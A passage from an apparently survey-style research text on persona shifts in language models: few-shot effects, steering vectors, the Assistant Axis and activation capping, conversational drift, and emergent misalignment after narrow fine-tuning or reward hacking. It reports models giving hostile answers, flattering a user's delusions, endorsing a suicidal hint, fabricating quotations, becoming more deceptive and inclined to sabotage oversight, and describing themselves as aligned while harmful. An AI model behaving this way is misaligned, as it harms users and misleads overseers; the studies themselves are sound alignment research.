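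In Gemini, the finance examples had the strongest effect when the prompt contained two to eight of them. Longer prompts led to more refusals and a smaller gap. Neither the simple formula nor the discounted one predicts this, since in both, every additional example of a voice makes that voice more likely. Post-training may have taught the model to recognise a long run of bad answers as an attempt to manipulate it, so that past some point more examples make a refusal more likely. The training that Anil and colleagues tried in 2024 did not achieve this.

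The absence of a gap in the other models is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues counted misaligned answers, while Anil and colleagues measured probabilities, which can show a change long before a misaligned answer appears. In the worked example, seven examples make the one-in-a-trillion fanatic about a million times more likely, but he would still appear in only about one answer in a million. Examples may therefore have no effect on the dispositions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, or the models' hostile voices may have priors so low that eight examples aren't enough to make them appear. To find out which, researchers would need to measure how the probability of misaligned answers changes as the number of examples grows.

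## Changing internal activations, and drift in ordinary conversation

Instructions and examples change a model's activations through the text in its prompt. Researchers can also change them directly with a steering vector, a direction in activation space that strengthens or weakens a trait. The prompt stays the same, so a change in the answer can't come from the model following a new instruction.

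### How researchers find and use a trait direction

The usual method compares answers that show a trait with answers that don't. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, researchers can have a model answer the same questions once as a flatterer and once candidly. They record the activations at one layer for every answer, average them within each set and take the difference:

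v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

The subtraction cancels most of what the two sets share, such as the subject of the questions and the grammar of English. To use the vector, researchers replace each activation h with

h + a v

while the model is writing. A positive a pushes the model towards the trait and a negative a pushes it away. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for candid ones. Then v is (2, 0), and with a at 0.5, an activation of (1.2, 4) becomes (2.2, 4). The first number moves by half the gap between flattery and candour, and the second doesn't change.

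In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated this method and called the resulting directions persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The traits included sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts) and evil. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, defines evil as seeking to harm and manipulate people out of malice, with satisfaction in their pain, which is a hostile persona rather than an extreme stance.

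According to Lu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to strengthen or weaken these traits, to monitor them, and to detect when fine-tuning had shifted a model's character. Chen and colleagues also proposed steering a model during fine-tuning to prevent such shifts.

A trait doesn't necessarily depend on one direction, though. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic and a judge, that weren't designed to affect sycophancy. Vectors for selected critical roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model. They pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-built vector, and their strength still needed tuning for the task.

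Steering is also unreliable. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that its effect varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer, and can weaken on prompts unlike those used to build the vector. If a model doesn't respond to a steering vector, its disposition may be robust or the vector may be poor. Side effects are hard to judge too. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model's personality left its scores on tests of knowledge and truthfulness unchanged or slightly better, but the system set the steering strengths automatically, and they were close to zero on the knowledge test.

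### Directions for political ideology

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a left–right direction in three old models with 7 billion parameters each. They had each model begin a statement by each of 552 American politicians, then trained linear probes to predict the politician's score on DW-NOMINATE, which places lawmakers on a liberal-to-conservative scale based on their votes. Each probe read one attention head, a small component of the model. For politicians left out of the training, the best probe's predictions in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores, compared with about 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores.

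Probes trained only on politicians also ranked 400 news outlets by slant, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so the probes seem to detect a more general left–right direction rather than scores the models had memorised.

Kim and colleagues then used the probes for steering. They changed the activation x of each of the most predictive heads to

x + α σ θ

where θ is the probe's list of weights, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and α sets the strength and direction. The models wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues. Larger values of α made the statements more conservative, with a correlation of 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.40 for the other two models. The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and weaker on free speech. When α went beyond 30 in either direction, the text became incoherent or incomplete, so this method couldn't push the models' opinions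 indefinitely far.

The probes also give a reading for each token, so researchers can see how the readings change within a balanced answer. When one of the models wrote an essay on immigration, a probe gave liberal readings during the arguments in favour and conservative readings during the arguments against. A balanced essay may therefore alternate between two partisan voices, as we would expect if a model is a mixture of voices. Kim and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and didn't test it systematically.

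In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, her probe scored the Republican one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the difference between the two parties' average activations. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. But her probe is also a single direction, so the gap may only mean that subtracting averages is a poor way to find the best direction.

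Steering along this direction could reverse the model's position. When the model completed a sentence about Medicare for All, steering it left produced praise for universal coverage, while steering it right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers" in a quotation attributed to a real Republican congressman. Tam couldn't trace the quotation to anything the congressman had said, and the model fabricated similar quotations when steered either way.

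Other examples were less consistent. Pushes in both directions led the model to oppose repealing Obamacare. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the push to the left produced criticism attributed to Barack Obama, and the push to the right ended with an argument that a larger court would be constitutional. The direction affects partisan content, but it doesn't reliably determine which side the model takes.

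Tam also removed the partisan component altogether, but this did not consistently make the output neutral. A sentence about Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, but the one about Medicare for All came out conservative and others leaned left. The model's moderation therefore does not seem to be just a value of zero on this direction. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread across the model's weights, that other partisan directions may remain, or that later layers may restore what she removed. Her prompts were unfinished sentences, which the model continued much as a base model would, so steering might affect answers to a user differently.

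Political steering also works outside English. Gurgurov and colleagues found that a simple intervention on the activations reliably shifted political positions in several languages. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) maps the vectors for different languages into a shared space and uses them to reduce political bias.

### The Assistant among 275 characters

Lu and colleagues studied whole characters rather than single traits or ideologies, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With another language model's help, they wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, as well as 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under each prompt gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role and separated full performances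 from partial ones. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role's full performances and, separately, its partial ones. Each average is a point in what they call persona space.

They analysed these points with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The points had thousands of dimensions, but 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with roles such as consultant, evaluator and reviewer at one end and characters such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan at the other.

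The default Assistant was almost at the edge of this component, at a distance of 3% of the range covered by the roles. On the next nine components, it was 27% to 50% of the range from the nearest edge. This counts against the idea that the default is an average of all the voices a model has learned, since an average would be near the middle of every component. However, the middle depends on the list of roles, and a list with fewer ghosts would have shifted it.

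The Assistant Axis, the difference between the default Assistant and the average role, points in roughly the same direction as the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference to find the axis in other models, because the first component may not always separate the Assistant from other roles.

"Moderate" was among the five traits closest to the default only in Gemma. Qwen's list included "pensive" and "meticulous", and Llama's included "diplomatic" and "patient". "Zealot" was among the five roles furthest from the default in both Gemma and Llama, but so were "fool", "hoarder" and "narcissist". In Qwen, the furthest roles included a pirate and a comedian. So the Assistant is far from a fanatic, but about as far from many harmless characters. The distance seems to depend more on manner than on opinions.

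Some of this structure exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models described more therapists and consultants, more traits such as friendliness, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The researchers conclude that the Assistant draws mostly on helpful human characters in the training text and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

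### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger, to test whether the axis affects behaviour. The models normally play these roles while still saying that they are AI systems. When steered away from the Assistant, they more often adopted the role completely. For example, Qwen in the role of an economist normally named the company that developed it when asked where it came from, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama invented human and non-human identities about equally often, while Gemma more often invented non-human ones.

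Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma speak like theatrical mystics, in esoteric prose, whatever the prompt. Moving a model away from its default persona therefore doesn't by itself turn it into a political extremist or a villain. A hostile persona has to come from something else, such as the prompt.

Steering towards the Assistant made the models much less likely to give harmful answers when playing roles chosen to produce them. Refusals rose only slightly in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. In the role of an eco-extremist, for example, Llama normally suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against businesses that damage the environment, but after steering it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Steering away from the Assistant increased harmful answers slightly, though strong steering also made the writing worse.

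### Drift in ordinary conversation

A model can also move away from the Assistant when nobody has steered it or asked it to play a role. Lu and colleagues had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and the nature of AI. The models stayed in the Assistant's usual range while helping with code and writing, but moved far towards the other end of the axis in conversations about emotional problems or their own nature. This happened in all three models, whichever of three language models played the user.

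The messages that led to low positions on the axis included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its experiences, and requests to write in a particular author's voice. Practical questions, technical explanations and editing kept the model near the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues then tested how well a user's latest message predicted the model's position in its next answer. They represented each of 15,000 messages as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and fitted a regression. The regression explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. They conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before.

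This would make drift more a response to each new message than a gradual change over the conversation. But the messages came from four very different kinds of conversation, and if the latest message is about code, the earlier ones probably were too. The regression therefore can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier ones, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

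One conversation shows how a model can return to its default persona. The simulated user first gave Qwen the role of a broker who arranges insider trading, and Qwen consistently answered requests for unethical information. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and Qwen's activations gradually returned to the Assistant's range. When the user next asked for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although the original role was still in the context. A robust disposition should return in this way, but so would a default mode that follows the latest cue, because practical questions are also cues for the Assistant.

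In other simulated conversations, nobody assigned a harmful role and the outcome was worse. One user came to believe they had awakened a conscious mind. Qwen hedged at first but later called the user a pioneer, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In another, Llama presented itself as a distressed user's companion and eventually endorsed a remark that hinted at suicide. In both conversations, the model's position on the axis fell as its answers became more harmful.

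Long coding sessions can weaken the default persona too. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents, models that edit files and run programs. They used one session of 9,643 steps to compare 23 models. At 12 points in the session, they copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question about itself in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect what came later. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no favourite programming language, but choose Python partway through the session.

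A judge rated the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the Assistant). In 17 of the 23 models, the average score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after meaningless filler text of the same length. The drop often appeared by the first measurement and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect, so the history of one particular session didn't cause the drop.

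These results don't directly contradict those of Lu and colleagues, who measured activations while the models were answering questions about code. A model may remain the Assistant while it works and lose some of its reserve when the user asks about the model itself. The shift is also mild, since a preference for Python is neither extreme nor hostile. But hedging is part of what people mean by moderation, and the model hedged less without any pressure to do so. Ding and colleagues asked about the model itself, so it is unclear whether a long coding session would also make its political answers less guarded.

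### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model that has left the Assistant persona is more likely to do harm. In the first turn, a model played one of the 275 roles and answered a question unrelated to the role. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful requests. The further the model was from the Assistant in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation.

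Whether a model gives harmful answers depends partly on its distance from the Assistant, but much also depends on the role. Models close to the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. Some distant characters often did, while others, such as the angel, were much safer. Lu and colleagues interpret distance as making harmful traits possible. A monitor that used distance alone would miss few dangerous personas, but it would also flag harmless ones, such as poets and ghosts.

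### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant could make a model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the model strays too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activation h on that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 10. If the position is 14, the minimum of 4 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change. If the position is 4, the minimum of −6 and 0 is −6, so the formula adds 6 units of v and raises the position to 10. The parts of the activation perpendicular to v stay the same.

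The researchers applied the cap to neighbouring layers in both models, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. The best value of τ was the 25th percentile of positions recorded across the default and role-playing answers. With these settings, harmful answers to the role prompts fell by nearly 60%, while scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence stayed about the same or improved slightly. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

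When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with the cap in place, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. Qwen still played the insider-trading broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

If a model gave harmful answers to 80% of the role prompts, a 60% reduction would still leave it giving them to about 32%. Lu and colleagues chose the cap's settings using these same tests, so the cap may work less well on new prompts. None of the models was among the most capable of its time, and none used extended reasoning before answering. Only someone with access to a model's activations can apply the cap, so users of a commercial product depend on its developer to do so.

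The success of capping is evidence that position on the axis helps cause harmful answers. The need for an external limit also suggests that post-training hadn't given these models a strong enough tendency to return to the Assistant by themselves.

### Whether one direction captures the persona

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line probably can't describe everything about the Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for finer structure with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of directions, called features, chosen from tens of thousands. Many features match a recognisable concept. The team compared Gemma 3 4B as the default Assistant, as one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the author of a story.

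The model kept much of the Assistant persona while playing assigned characters. In a middle layer, the Assistant and the role-played characters shared 44 of the features that passed the researchers' filters, while the Assistant and the stories shared only 7. When the researchers strengthened certain features in an early layer, the Assistant interrupted a role it was already playing to comment on how it would play the part. The Assistant here resembles an actor who remains present behind the character. This seems to conflict with Gilg and colleagues' failure to find the Assistant's preferences behind a villain, but the four characters here were harmless, and the shared features concern identity and manner more than values.

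Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate the detached Assistant from a model immersed in a role or a story. When users expressed strong emotions, these features sometimes changed without any request for role-play, and the Assistant became theatrical. Gemma entered this state at once, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. The researchers regard this change as a feature-level counterpart to drift along the Assistant Axis. Their result supports the finding about emotional conversations and comes from a different method, though the models were much smaller.

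Kozlowski and colleagues make a more basic criticism. They object to treating a persona as a direction added to an otherwise fixed space. In their experiments, political personas changed which concepts the model linked with "good", so a steering vector or monitor built on the Assistant may work differently when the model adopts a different persona. But the two political personas' spaces remained very similar overall, and the researchers didn't test the Assistant Axis.

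The axis also varies by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) rebuilt the direction from the Assistant and five distant roles. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the published axis, so the direction doesn't depend on the full list of 275 roles. The similarity between a language's own Assistant direction and the English one averaged 0.92 for languages with plenty of training text, but 0.71 for those with little. The average projection was also lower in the languages with little training text, at 20 compared with 47. The model may therefore be less firmly in the Assistant persona in these languages, or it may represent every character less distinctly in a language it has seen less of.

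## Narrow fine-tuning that changes the whole persona

Fine-tuning affects every later conversation, unlike a prompt or a steering vector. The discovery of emergent misalignment in early 2025 showed that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. This matters because companies routinely fine-tune models on a few thousand examples of a single task, such as writing code in a house style, and expect them to behave as before on everything else.

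### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code. Each reply was only code, with a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, which it had rarely done before. It also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI systems should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and recommendations of violence to users who had asked for ordinary advice.

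The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight selected questions, while the fine-tuned model gave them 20% of the time. Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still acceptable, even though these questions were chosen to bring out the effect, and only 6% of its answers to the wider set were misaligned. The training made a hostile persona much more common but didn't eliminate the Assistant persona.

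The researchers trained other copies of GPT-4o to find out what in the data mattered. Copies trained on secure code showed no similar effect. Copies trained on the same insecure code also showed no similar effect when the user in each example had asked for flawed code, for instance for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code as well as to the code. Inoculation prompting, a training method meant to prevent emergent misalignment, relies on the same idea.

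The educational version doesn't prevent misalignment in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on the much smaller Qwen2.5 14B, models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on plain insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

Betley and colleagues also compared their insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models complied as trained but showed no comparable hostility when asked innocent questions. The insecure-code models gave hostile answers to innocent questions, yet they usually refused openly harmful requests. A low refusal rate and a hostile persona are therefore different kinds of displacement, and a test for one can miss the other.

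The effect was stronger in more capable models. It was nearly absent in weaker models such as GPT-4o mini, but reached about 50% on the selected questions in GPT-4.1. Other researchers found that the rate also rose with size in the Qwen and Llama families, though not in Gemma. A capable model generalises more from its training examples, which is usually an advantage but here extends the harmful behaviour beyond the fine-tuning task.

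The format of a question affects how often the hostile persona appears. Betley and colleagues instructed a model in its system prompt to be evil, then had it continue sequences of numbers. Its answers often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these sequences without the system prompt. The resulting model gave misaligned answers mostly when a question had a structure similar to the training examples. Likewise, the insecure-code models were more hostile when asked to answer in the form of code.

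Stopping the training early doesn't seem to solve the problem. The researchers tested copies of a Qwen coding model every ten steps during training on secure or insecure code. After about 40 steps, the probability of misaligned answers kept rising in the insecure-code copies but levelled off or fell in the secure-code copies. The insecure-code copies had started to learn their task before then but were still improving at it, so there was no obvious point at which they had learned the task without also becoming more misaligned.

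Emergent misalignment doesn't depend on post-training, so the tendency must already exist after pre-training and can't be just a side effect of how developers create the Assistant. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of the Qwen coding model on insecure code. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they asked their questions inside a programming task and counted only answers with harmful content beyond the security flaws. The base model gave misaligned answers more often than the chat version, although the line between insecure code and hostile content is blurry in this test.

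### From bad advice to harmless errors

Fine-tuning on bad advice has a stronger effect than fine-tuning on insecure code. Turner and colleagues (2025), cited by Betley and colleagues, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended this to eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For each subject, they wrote one set of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and the subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect on average. A reviewer looking only for obvious errors could therefore miss the more damaging dataset.

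The researchers also varied the share of bad answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers to health questions were subtly wrong, but for coding it appeared only when 75% of the answers contained insecure code. Fine-tuning on the bad advice made a version of GPT-4o without safety training about as misaligned as the standard version, so safety training gave no visible protection.

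Fine-tuning can change a model's whole persona even if the training data is harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels, from slightly wrong to nonsensical. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst, and the model lost little general ability.

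The more the original model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then took 12 facts from current events and, for each one, prepared two sets of training data that asserted the same falsehood. One set came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and the other from a model given a coherent world in which it was true. The second set produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and models trained on it came to believe the falsehood more deeply. The researchers attribute the misalignment to the conflict between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true. Another possibility is that the model learns to be someone who lies, since training on false answers also shifted its activations towards dishonesty and scheming.

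*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), a follow-up by Betley and others, extends the finding to training on facts that each look harmless but together point to a historical figure. If a model can take on a whole character from such facts, a developer can't find the problem by checking the training examples one at a time.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each, can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues used it to train OpenAI's o3-mini. When they gave higher scores to incorrect advice or insecure code, the model became broadly misaligned. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training, which was not the case in the experiments with written examples.

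Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task, is a more realistic case because developers can reward it by accident. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and others as evidence that reward hacking in realistic training can cause emergent misalignment. In a milder result from OpenAI, a model that learned to cheat on real programming problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but scored 0% on the main test of misalignment. Reward hacking can therefore change some of a model's behaviour without making it hostile in conversation.

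### Two explanations

Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of explanation for why training on a narrow task changes a model's whole character. In one, the model infers what kind of character is speaking. An assistant that secretly plants security flaws is more likely to be malicious than helpful, so thousands of such examples give malicious characters more weight, much as examples in a prompt do. The malicious character then appears on every subject because characters aren't specific to subjects. If the user asked for flawed code, a helpful assistant would have written it too, so the same code is weak evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues' account of persona selection explains emergent misalignment this way.

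In the other explanation, the spread is a by-product of optimisation. Each training step changes the weights so as to reduce the penalty L on the training examples. For plain gradient descent with a small step size η, the effect on any other behaviour M is approximately

ΔM ≈ −η ⟨∇L, ∇M⟩

Here ∇L is a list of how much the penalty would change with each weight, and ∇M is the same list for the other behaviour. If the two lists are unrelated, their inner product is close to zero and M hardly changes. But if some of the weights that help a model write insecure code also affect how it talks about power or violence, training on that code will change both. This can happen even if the model hasn't represented any character.

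A model trained only on bad medical advice can reduce its penalty by becoming reckless in general or only about medicine. The narrower solution needs an extra condition, and nothing in the data penalises a model for leaving it out. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that models learn the broad solution because it is easier for the optimiser. This is compatible with both explanations, since general recklessness could be easy to learn because the model already has a reckless character or because the relevant weights overlap.

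The explanations differ on what the model should already contain before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning works because the model infers what kind of character is speaking, the model should have a representation of bad characters that covers many subjects, and blocking it should prevent bad behavior from spreading to other subjects. Bad data from several subjects should also have a stronger effect than the same amount from one, because it is better evidence that the character is bad in general.

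### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features. They built it from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text to capture what the model had learned before post-training. They ran GPT-4o on their test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most. Finally, they steered the model with each selected feature to see which affected its behaviour.

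Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest usually responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the toxic persona feature. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. When they weakened it in the fine-tuned models, misalignment fell. The change in this feature's activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the test questions revealed any misalignment.

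Several of the other features concern sarcasm and satirical bad advice, so the resulting character isn't always a villain. A model trained on obviously wrong advice gave absurd or satirical answers more often than models trained on subtle errors did, so it may have learned to write as someone who is joking.

The reinforcement learning experiments support the idea that the character already existed. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information about how a bad adviser talks than a written example does. A model that becomes broadly hostile from so little information is probably drawing on something it had already learned. After this training, o3-mini also sometimes mentioned an alternative character in its written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona, whereas the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

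*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the Assistant's identity. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

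Strengthening an ordinary Assistant feature could also reverse the change. In Llama 3.1 8B trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. The Assistant's features were evidently still present after the training.

### Removing a persona subspace during training

Steering shows that a feature can produce hostile answers, but fine-tuning might normally produce them in another way. Nadaf tested this by removing part of the model's representation of character during fine-tuning.

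Nadaf extracted a subspace, a set of a few directions in activation space, for each of four subjects from Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The subjects were medicine, finance, sports and code. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the speaker's supposed character. The four subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random subspaces would.

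During fine-tuning on bad advice, he removed the shared subspace from the activations at each step:

h ← h − Σ_j ⟨h, u_j⟩ u_j

The u_j are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. The formula subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along each one, leaving the rest of h unchanged.

This intervention reduced the share of misaligned answers from the fine-tuned model from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf then added the persona subspace to the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice. As he increased the strength, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent.

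These results are strong evidence that the spread depends on a structure the model had before fine-tuning, but it is less clear what that structure does. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, reducing its score on the narrow task from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf might therefore have removed the ability to represent a bad character, rather than something specific to misalignment. He extracted the subspace from a chat model, so it could come from post-training rather than pre-training. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

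All these measurements come from one model, and two further tests gave weaker support. Before training, Nadaf used an inner product like the one above to calculate how the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers. A step on insecure code would push the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more than a step on the educational version, so the apparent intent mattered. But a step on ordinary, harmless chat would push it at least as far as a step on insecure code, so much of what happens in the first step has nothing to do with bad characters.

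He also kept the total amount of bad data constant and spread it over four subjects. By his main measure, the probability of misaligned answers rose more than it did when he combined the weight changes from models trained on each subject separately, as expected if the model makes inferences about the speaker. But the effect reversed on a related measure that also counted changes in the probability of good answers. When the models generated answers, 26.9% were misaligned after training on four subjects, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one, but this difference was too uncertain to count as evidence.

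### How much depends on the training data

A switch to an evil persona should affect all subjects, but fine-tuned models aren't equally hostile on every prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the differences are predictable from the training data. They recorded how six open models represented 822 prompts before fine-tuning, and compared each prompt with the average representation c of the training data:

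distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

Here h is the model's activation for the prompt, and the distance is 0 when h and c point in the same direction. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or bad advice and had a judge score how evil their answers were. Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. These figures are for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so individual answers are harder to predict.

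Li and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned models with the original models instructed to play an evil character. In the instructed models, the correlation between distance and evil answers averaged only −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. However, the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that a learned persona would appear equally on all prompts. A model could instead learn to adopt a hostile character only in certain circumstances, as the experiments with number sequences suggest. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against a complete switch of persona than against a partial one.

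Li and colleagues changed only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code that returned the same bad recommendations. These changes reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. If the model were simply inferring the speaker's character from the content, the format shouldn't matter this much.

Their results also challenge the idea that every model has one misalignment direction. They fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice, which made 4.5% of its answers misaligned. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the one found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Nadaf's subspace did cover both medicine and code, but he extracted it by changing the description of the speaker, not by comparing misaligned models. A model may have a common representation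 of reckless speakers even if different datasets lead it to misbehave in different ways.

The source of the text also matters. Vetter and colleagues tested whether exposure to hostile characters is enough to make a model hostile. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and many of these were about villains, domination and abuse. They then trained models on a question-and-answer dataset that used some of the pages as answers, with the formatting changed but the human writing kept. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, from a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time.

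They then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training Gemma 3 27B on these produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers, with less than 10% incoherent. Training the same model on new questions and answers based on random pages produced 4.0%, so both the subject matter and the way of writing contributed. Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

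Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the role of the Assistant. A cruel answer in the Assistant's usual style suggests that the Assistant is a villain, whereas a web page about a villain only shows what villains are like. This fits the idea that the model infers what the speaker is like, but the researchers can't tell whether the effect depends on the structure of the answers or on some other property of machine-written text.

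### An inconsistent character

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether a model that has adopted a malicious persona also describes itself as malicious. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, showed each resulting model a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled more. They also asked each model 350 other questions ten times each and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

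| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |

The models trained on legal and security advice were among the most harmful, yet they always identified themselves as aligned. The models also differed when researchers showed each one its own answer beside an alternative and asked which it was more likely to give. When its own answer was very harmful, the model trained on financial advice chose it 99% of the time, while the model trained on insecure code chose it only 14% of the time. The insecure-code model chose its own harmless answers 97% of the time.

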